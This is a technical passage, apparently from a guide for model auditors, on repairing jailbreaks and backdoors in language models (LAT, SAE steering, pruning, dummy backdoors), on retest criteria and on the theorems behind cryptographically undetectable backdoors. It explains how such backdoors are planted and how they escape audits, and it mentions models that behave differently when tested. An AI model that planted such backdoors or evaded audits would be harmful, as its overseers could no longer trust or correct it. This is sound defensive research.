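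The damage can be smaller. Chen and colleagues trained a slightly older Llama model with targeted LAT, and it lost only two points on standard benchmarks. A judge preferred its replies to the original's 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

The size of the perturbation may explain the difference. Assogba and colleagues limited it to 6.0 for all four models. For their own version of LAT, Chen and colleagues used a length of 1.5 for Llama and 15 for Qwen, which suggests that Qwen's activations are on a larger scale. The limit of 6.0 might then have been too large for Llama and too small for Qwen, which would fit the table. This is only a guess, because the two studies perturbed different layers, but an auditor should choose the limit separately for each model.

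### Training against more kinds of failure

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier versions of LAT cover too few behaviors. Each search produces a single perturbation, which either makes a fixed harmful reply likely or removes the refusal direction. The perturbed model then tends to misbehave only by doing what the user asked. Real jailbreaks also elicit harmful content in the form of role play, hypothetical scenarios, code or text in another language.

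Their target-free version, from October 2026, has no harmful reply to aim for. It learns 64 perturbations together, adds each one at layer 10, and measures the average shift it causes at layer 20 across eight harmful requests. These 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$. The search then increases the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values:

$$\lVert C \rVert_{*} = \sum_i \sigma_i.$$

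Suppose two perturbations each cause a shift of length 1. The singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 0 if the shifts point the same way, for a sum of about 1.41, and 1 and 1 if they are perpendicular, for a sum of 2. The search therefore favors perturbations whose effects are strong, similar across requests, and different from one another. Chen and colleagues read the replies and found that different perturbations led to code, role play, other languages or plain compliance. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses under all of these perturbations.

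The next table compares the two versions. The harm score is an average calculated from the individual results for seven kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Measure | Original | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harm score | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Over-refusal | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
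| Llama 3 8B | Harm score | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Harm score | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Over-refusal | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

An attack that hides the request in computer code provides the best evidence for their argument. Targeted LAT only reduced the attack's score on Llama from 22.3 to 19.2, while the target-free version reduced it to 8.3. This attack accounts for about two-thirds of the target-free version's advantage on Llama. Targeted LAT did slightly better against an attack that puts harmful examples in the prompt.

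In a separate test, Chen and colleagues learned 512 perturbations, then trained one model against all of them and another against only the 64 most different ones. The two models were about equally robust, and both did better than a model trained against a single targeted perturbation. This suggests variety matters more than quantity. They didn't try 64 similar perturbations, which would have been a more direct test.

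The figures may understate over-refusal, because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from the same over-refusal benchmark. The main tests covered only jailbreaks, so they don't show whether target-free LAT removes backdoors. Every version of LAT here adds a vector to the activations, but Chen and colleagues think real jailbreaks probably change activations in more complicated ways than a limited set of added vectors can fully cover.

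### Using perturbations to search for flaws

An auditor can also stop LAT before the weights change and read what the perturbed model writes. If a perturbation makes the mail firm's model list other customers' orders, the model is capable of that failure, though perhaps no customer message could produce the perturbed activations.

A harmful reply is weak evidence by itself, because even random perturbations can cause one, and a large enough perturbation can probably make almost any model misbehave. In one run by Chen and colleagues, 17% of the replies were harmful before the search had improved the perturbations, and the share rose to about 70% within a few steps.

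*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* uses a similar search without a target. The search detected backdoors trained into a small Qwen model on a simple arithmetic task. It also found vectors with odd but harmless effects, such as making a model treat "How do I mine for diamonds?" as a question about a fantasy game. Qin and colleagues based their search for triggers partly on this method.

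A sensible approach for the mail firm would be to group the perturbed replies by meaning and read a few from each group. The auditor could then run a large collection of real messages and known attacks through the unperturbed model, find any whose activations are close to the perturbed ones, and try variations on those messages. If any of these messages or variations produces the bad reply, the auditor has a finding. If no activations are close, the perturbation is still worth investigating, because a planted trigger could produce activations that no ordinary message does.

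The same uncertainty applies when LAT is used as a repair. Some of the training may protect the model against internal states that never occur, while making it refuse more harmless requests.

### Steering with SAE features

Assogba and colleagues' own defense leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts SAE features while the model runs. To choose the features, they paired a harmful request by itself with the same request inside a jailbreak, averaged each feature's activation over the request's tokens in both versions, and took the difference. After doing this for 2,020 pairs, they used a statistical test to keep the features that consistently shifted in one direction. The defense adds the average shift back to the highest-ranked of these, which mostly means strengthening features that jailbreaks had weakened.

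For fixed settings, the whole correction is a single vector that software can calculate in advance and add to the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, and adding it is about 29 times faster than running the SAE on every token. This is probably as close as a language model gets to a short patch. The patch is hard to explain, because the three highest-ranked features for Llama have labels about free speech law, web links and musicians.

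The auditor can set how strongly the defense acts. When Assogba and colleagues limited its strength so that no ability score fell by more than 10 points, the four models' safety scores rose from a range of 53–68 to 63–74. At full strength, safety scores exceeded 98, but the replies became unreadable or nearly so.

At the 10-point limit, filtering incoming prompts with OpenAI's moderation service worked better than the SAE defense, raising the safety scores to between 79 and 84. The filter also did better against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. If the auditor accepts losses of up to 25 points, the SAE defense does better than the filter against PAIR on three of the four models. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because it does not account for ordinary messages the filter might block. Even so, the mail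 firm should probably try a filter before it accepts a large loss in how well its model follows instructions.

### Switching off a backdoor by steering

Steering without an SAE is simpler because the auditor only needs a direction, and a probe that detects when a model is about to misbehave seems to provide one. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights by pushing the models' activations along such a direction. They built it from the six questions that Anthropic had used for its defection probes.

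The direction worked no better than random directions. No single perturbation disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but this method requires knowing the trigger, and finding it is much of the auditor's problem.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), another November study, suggests why a good probe can be a poor tool for repair. It compares directions for three concepts in three models, and in each model the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that changes behavior most. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations tested across layers. But for the third concept, whether the model lacks the answer to a question, the probe's direction steered almost as strongly as the best alternative in two models.

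A probe can still be useful for deciding when to steer. The study also tested steering a model to admit that it didn't know an answer only when the probe indicated uncertainty. This protected correct answers, though it passed the study's full test in only one model. The mail firm's auditor could try something similar with refusals, which might avoid steering the model towards refusal on every harmless message.

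### Pruning the neurons behind a backdoor

Pruning removes or weakens parts of a model. DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first searches for a string that sets off the backdoor. It starts with "!!!" and uses gradients to replace these tokens until the model responds to harmful requests much as it does to harmless ones. The strings it finds usually look like nonsense, but they work about as well as the real triggers.

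The method then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the string. It selects neurons that become much more active, or whose activation changes sign, and multiplies their weights by a small factor. The paper gives this factor as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. On average, the method changed only 0.1% of the neurons.

Across five backdoored models, the average share of harmful requests answered fell from 65% to about 3%, while the models kept about 97% of their ordinary ability. But when the researchers reduced the selected weights much closer to zero, that ability collapsed, evidently because the neurons that carry the backdoor are also used for ordinary tasks.

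An auditor would find this harder than the results suggest. The search keeps a string only if it works at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a real auditor wouldn't know how often the original trigger works. Similar gradient searches also find jailbreak strings in models that nobody has tampered with, so a working string doesn't prove the model has a backdoor. If it doesn't have one, pruning the neurons that the string affects would weaken parts of the model used for ordinary tasks.

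Simple fine-tuning on safe replies was nearly as good for some models. It reduced the rate to between 1% and 3% on two Qwen models and Gemma 2 9B, but only to about 53% on the two Llama models. A backdoor can survive such training, as in Anthropic's sleeper agents, so the auditor should try fine-tuning early but not rely on it.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, this training should also disable the original one.

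To check this assumption, they measured the average change that each trigger causes in the activations:

$$\mathbf{c}(t) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left[ \mathbf{h}(x \text{ with trigger } t) - \mathbf{h}(x) \right].$$

They compared backdoors triggered by a word, a writing style or a sentence pattern, all of which made the model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. Some of this similarity may be due to the backdoors producing similar replies.

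The repair first plants the backdoor by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger and get harmful replies, mixed with examples of refusals when there is no trigger. It then trains the model on another 200 examples that pair the dummy trigger with refusals. The table gives the percentage of 99 harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B didn't refuse when the unknown trigger was present.

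| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| General-purpose pruning | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

BEEAR, a method related to LAT, trains a model against harmful perturbations. It did fairly well on the random string, but the model's score for ordinary helpfulness fell from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.6. With the dummy backdoor, the score rose slightly to 5.4. The method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral's helpfulness fell by about half a point.

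These are the best backdoor results among the repairs compared here, but the auditor has to know what the hidden backdoor does. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different behaviors, which would take more resources and might make the model less capable. They haven't tested the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently from the likely dummies.

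A model that refuses almost everything would also score well in the table. The helpfulness score should expose the worst cases, but the main experiments didn't include harmless requests that sound risky.

If the mail firm finds a backdoor in a stranger's checkpoint, it should usually replace the model. Whoever planted one backdoor may have planted another, and a repair aimed at the first could leave the second working. Repair makes more sense for jailbreaks, since a replacement would probably be vulnerable to them too, or for a model that the firm has spent a lot of money fine-tuning.

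### Testing the model after a repair

The retest should begin by repeating the original test with the same input, settings and grader. If the story jailbreak used to work in 30 of 100 runs, 300 runs in which it never works would put the new rate below about 1%. For a backdoor, the auditor should also try shortened and altered versions of the trigger, since these often work too.

A model may pass that test only because it has learned to recognize the example. The auditor also needs attacks that nobody used to choose or tune the repair, including some that adapt to the repaired model. In the experiments by Assogba and colleagues, the unrepaired models had safety scores of 53 to 68 against fixed attacks but only 17 to 22 against PAIR. The SAE defense at the 10-point limit raised the PAIR scores to only 25 to 36.

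Over-refusal needs its own test because ordinary messages seldom resemble harmful requests. Suppose 50 of the firm's 5,000 daily messages are harmless but sound risky, such as a customer asking for the address on a gift order they placed. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured for Llama, the original model would wrongly refuse about five of these a day, and the model repaired with targeted LAT would refuse about 19.

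The auditor should check written answers as well as multiple-choice scores. A model may pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test even if it can no longer write a usable reply. Harabor and colleagues found that such tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, and the LAT results for Gemma 2 9B show a similar gap.

For the story jailbreak, the firm and its auditor might agree on these tests before the repair begins. The limits are examples, and another firm might reasonably choose different ones.

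| Test | What the auditor runs | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original finding | The story jailbreak, 300 times | No failures |
| Close variants | 100 new stories that ask for another customer's order | No more than 2 successes |
| Fresh attacks | 20 hours of attacks by someone who had no part in the repair | No jailbreak that works on several kinds of request |
| Over-refusal | 300 harmless messages that sound risky, before and after the repair | An increase of no more than 2 percentage points |
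| Written answers | 200 past customer letters, with staff comparing old and new drafts without knowing which is which | Staff prefer the new draft, or see no difference, for at least 90% of letters |
| Multiple choice | A standard knowledge test | A drop of no more than 1 point |
| Trigger scan | The same scan as in the first audit | No new leads |

The auditor should run all of this on the version the firm will deploy, after quantization and with any filter or steering vector in place. A repair changes the activations, so old probes, SAEs and alarm thresholds may no longer fit and need to be rechecked.

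If the repaired model fails the ability or over-refusal tests, the auditor can try a smaller perturbation or a weaker steering vector and retest with new prompts. If it passes, the firm should record the repaired model's hash and keep the unrepaired version, so the next auditor can compare the two and see which weights the repair changed.

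## What a clean audit cannot rule out

Even if the mail firm's repaired model passes every retest and the trigger scan finds nothing, the model could still have vulnerabilities. Part of the uncertainty is statistical, because every test has a sample size and a detection rate. But cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors would escape every test an auditor could feasibly run, even with access to all the weights. The auditor needs to know which models those proofs cover before writing a clean report.

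### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

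To define an undetectable backdoor, they compare two training procedures. The honest one, Train, returns a model. The attacker's, Backdoor, returns a model and a key. Both use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. A test $T$ examines one model and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\left| \Pr[T(\text{Backdoor}) = \text{flag}] - \Pr[T(\text{Train}) = \text{flag}] \right| \le \varepsilon,$$

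where $\varepsilon$ is too small to be of any use. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

In other words, every feasible test flags backdoored models about as often as clean ones. Suppose 1% of sellers plant a backdoor, and a scanner catches 70% of ordinary backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor is

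$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.30}{0.01 \times 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.3\%.$$

If the backdoors are undetectable, the scanner flags only 5% of the models that have them, the same rate at which it flags clean models. The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is still 1%, so the firm has learned nothing from it.

The definition has a black-box version, in which the test can only query the model, and a stronger white-box version, in which the test can also read every weight.

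### The theorems of 2022

The black-box theorem covers any procedure for training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, and nobody can forge one without the key. An auditor who only sends inputs therefore has no realistic chance of finding an input that makes the model behave differently from a clean version.

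Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, but an auditor who found it still could not produce an input that passes it. Even if the audit otherwise counts only reproducible behavior as a finding, the auditor should report such a mechanism, since an honest developer has no obvious reason to include one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a seller can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent never changes it, which would protect a backdoor from a buyer's fine-tuning. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would, however, notice that the training had no effect.

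The white-box theorem is much stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer and leaves the weights into that layer fixed at random values. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with a different nonlinear function assumes that another problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

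This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike the signature backdoor. Anyone who sees an application before and after the secret change can subtract one from the other and use the difference on other applications. The theorem does not establish whether the backdoor would survive further training.

### Obfuscated models and statistical undetectability

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the honest developer also obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation converts the model into a form that behaves the same but is extremely hard to understand. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that makes any two programs of equal size and identical behavior impossible to tell apart in practice.

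The version for language models also assumes that the attacker can hide a code in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest a pattern of typos as an illustration but don't build a working method, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The mail firm can also avoid this threat by refusing obfuscated models. Under the theorem, a backdoored model looks like other obfuscated models, which would look nothing like an ordinary Llama checkpoint.

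A third result, from July 2026, applies even to auditors with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for some deep networks, the honest and backdoored versions have almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$ numbers, any test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100, this is 0.01, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch at most about 6% of backdoored models.

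The theorem applies only to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses its input and never changes during training.
- The remaining layers preserve differences, so that a small change going in can't become a huge one coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The attacker's control is also narrower than in the loan example. With the key, the attacker can change any input considerably while barely changing the output, but can't choose the output. This could still do harm, for instance by making a system treat two different items as a match. Without the key, finding even one such pair of inputs is infeasible if the usual lattice problems are hard.

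Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small images of clothing, with a first layer that turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers. At that size, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little, and they leave the exact figure for later work. They also report that, with the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. That backdoor is undetectable but may give its owner little advantage.

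### Whether trained transformers are covered

None of these white-box theorems covers the mail firm's model. Its first layer is a learned table of tokens, not a random matrix. The model also has to give nearly the same reply to many differently worded letters, which is hard to reconcile with the theorems' requirement that differences between inputs be preserved.

The proofs compare a backdoored model with a known distribution of honest ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained model, so an attacker has no exact target to imitate and an auditor has no exact standard for what is normal. The lack of a proof for transformers doesn't show that a backdoor in one would be detectable.

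The theory is also moving closer to real models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves a form of undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, under different assumptions, and includes extensive experiments. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into transformer weights. They claim that an auditor with the weights still can't find an input that triggers the behavior, which is different from making the altered weights look normal.

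The 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features is fairly easy to program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard Python libraries. Their first version changed the model's answer for 87% of inputs with the real key and 49% with a fake one. Better settings raised the rate for the real key to over 99% and left the rate for the fake key near 50%. None of their statistical tests distinguished the backdoored models from clean ones.

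However, the models had at most 128 input numbers, and Collins and colleagues don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. They ran general-purpose statistical tests, not an attack designed to expose this backdoor. They also suggest that using the backdoor could leave evidence outside the model, because the attacker adds the same secret change to every input. A firm that keeps its input logs might notice the repetition even if the weights look clean.

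### Backdoors that come only from poisoned data

Attackers who can only supply training examples are much less able to hide a backdoor's trigger rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the case where the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If the examples teach the model to tell triggers from other inputs, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

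Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

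The result is of limited use to an auditor because the defender needs examples already labeled as triggers, and the mail firm has none. In another experiment, Kaneko generated examples with an existing trigger-search method that was given the planted reply. These examples worked as well as the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but mostly failed when it required ten strings together. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

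The theorem helps a company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data, because no cryptographic barrier prevents the company from learning the rule once it has collected enough triggered messages. The theorem gives the mail firm no such assurance, because the stranger who sold the firm its checkpoint could have set the weights directly.

Simple backdoors, such as the Lazarus edits, still leave traces because their makers haven't matched the distribution of honestly trained models. But the backdoors that scanners have found so far were made by researchers using known methods. A scan wouldn't reveal an undetectable backdoor in a public model, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

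### Code auditors can't be certain either

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a particular property, unless every program has the property or none does. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever send a password to a stranger. Someone could take any program that sends nothing, add an instruction at the end to send the password, and use the tool to find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s had already shown that no method can decide this for all programs, so the tool cannot exist.

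Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model with limits on the length of its input and reply. Such a model always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs, so an auditor could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many to try. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has more than $10^{510}$ possible inputs of 100 tokens.

The theorem also does not rule out tools that sometimes refuse to answer or reject harmless programs. The Rust compiler, for example, enforces rules that exclude some harmless programs but guarantee memory safety for code that uses only Rust's safe features. Nobody has comparable rules for training a capable language model.

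A clean audit also cannot rule out a backdoor added by the tools that turn source code into a running program. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. It also inserts this backdoor-adding code whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The source code of both programs can then be clean, so an auditor could read every line and find nothing. The white-box attack of 2022 is similar, because an attacker can tamper with the random numbers used in training without changing the training code or data.

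Software developers can reduce this risk by having independent people compile the same source with different tools and compare the results. Doing the same for a model would mean repeating the training run with the same data and random numbers, and allowing for rounding differences between processors. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a check that takes the client less work, in which the company proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were generated honestly. Producing the proof takes the company considerably more work than the training, and the approach doesn't protect a client who also relies on the company to choose the procedure.

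Deliberate obfuscation is a problem for auditors of both code and model weights. A code auditor can usually ask for readable source and treat a refusal as a warning, but a model auditor doesn't get that warning because weights are hard to read even when no one has obfuscated them.

Despite these limits, code auditors find many flaws, because most flaws are accidents that nobody has tried to hide. Most of the flaws that jailbreaks exploit are accidents too. The theorems about planted backdoors limit what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing, but they give no reason to stop looking for these accidental flaws.

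### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

An older idea was to make several copies of an input, add different random noise to each, and average the model's answers. Noise larger than the attacker's secret change to the input should drown out that change. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or corrupt the answers to all the inputs near a chosen one.

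The 2024 method asks the model about random inputs far from the original and calculates the answer from the replies. For example, take a program for addition modulo 1,000 that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and asks three questions:

$$7 + 38 = 45, \qquad 5 - 38 = 967, \qquad 45 + 967 = 12 \pmod{1{,}000}.$$

All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certain to be 12. The user never asks for 7 + 5 directly, so a wrong answer to that question doesn't affect the result.

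This works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions, including shallow decision trees. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. In the basic linear method, errors grow with the number of values in each input, so with 1,000 values, most of the original model's answers must be about 20,000 times more precise than the answer the user wants.

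Nobody knows how to calculate the right reply to a customer's letter from a model's replies to random letters. The closest practical substitute is to have a second model paraphrase each letter before the main model reads it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest a similar defense against their own attack, in which a second model corrects the typos, but they expect modified attacks could get around it. Paraphrasing would probably break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but it wouldn't reliably stop one that depends on the letter's meaning. The firm would also have to trust the second model.

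### Proving what a small model does

Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to prove something about every input a model could receive. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers trained to output the largest of $K$ numbers. It uses 102 proof strategies to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of models trained from 151 random starting points.

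With 64 possible numbers and $K = 4$, there are about 16.8 million inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. A compact proof replaces most of those runs with an argument about the weights. It might show that attention always favors larger numbers by some minimum margin, and that the rest of the calculation can't reverse the result. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the model works, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

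Proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because a proof has to assume the worst about any part of the calculation that the explanation leaves out, and these worst-case errors compound from layer to layer. Suppose the unexplained part of each layer adds an error of up to 0.1, and each later layer can double any error it receives. After 32 layers, the bound on the total error is over 400 million, which is useless even if the real error is tiny.

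An accuracy bound also doesn't rule out a backdoor. If a proof guarantees 99.9% accuracy on those 16.8 million inputs, the model could still be wrong on almost 17,000 of them, and an attacker needs only one. The auditor would need a guarantee for every input and a mathematical definition of the behavior to exclude. "Never reveal one customer's order to another" is clear to a person, but nobody has turned it into a formula over tokens.

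The compact proofs cover small models that do a single simple task, while the mail firm's model has eight billion weights. The later weight-based methods of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues are also limited to small networks, and they give estimates instead of proofs.

### Wording for a clean result

For now, an auditor can't certify the mail firm's model as free of backdoors or jailbreaks. The report can still be useful if it states what the auditor did and how often the tools miss flaws planted in copies of this model. Here is a possible statement, with invented results.

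> The auditor found no unresolved failures of the client's written rules in the tests below. This result applies to the 4-bit model with the file hash in the appendix, running with the listed software, processor and message filter. The auditor sent the model 3,000 messages drawn at random from last month's customer mail and found no failures, using an automated grader that catches about 80% of them. If future mail resembles last month's, the failure rate is below 0.13% with 95% confidence, which at 5,000 messages a day could still mean about six failures daily. Before the repair, two people attacked the model separately for ten hours each and found four jailbreaks. After the repair, none of the four worked in 300 attempts each, and a third person spent 20 hours on new attacks without finding a jailbreak that worked on several kinds of request. Other jailbreaks probably exist. A trigger scanner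 and an AI agent examined the weights for planted backdoors, but the auditor could not confirm any lead from either. The same tools found the backdoors in seven of ten copies of this model with planted backdoors, so the true detection rate for backdoors of those kinds could be from 35% to 93%. They also raised a false alarm on one of ten harmless copies. The auditor had no training data and no trusted earlier version of the model. If the seller edited the weights directly and tested them against public audit tools, the detection rate above may be far too high. The auditor knows of no method that can rule out a backdoor designed to resist detection. The auditor did not test messages in languages other than English, conversations longer than 20 messages, or the connection to the order database. The tests also cannot show whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The client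 should keep its input logs, have an employee approve any reply that contains order details, and repeat the tests after any change to the weights, number format, software or filter.
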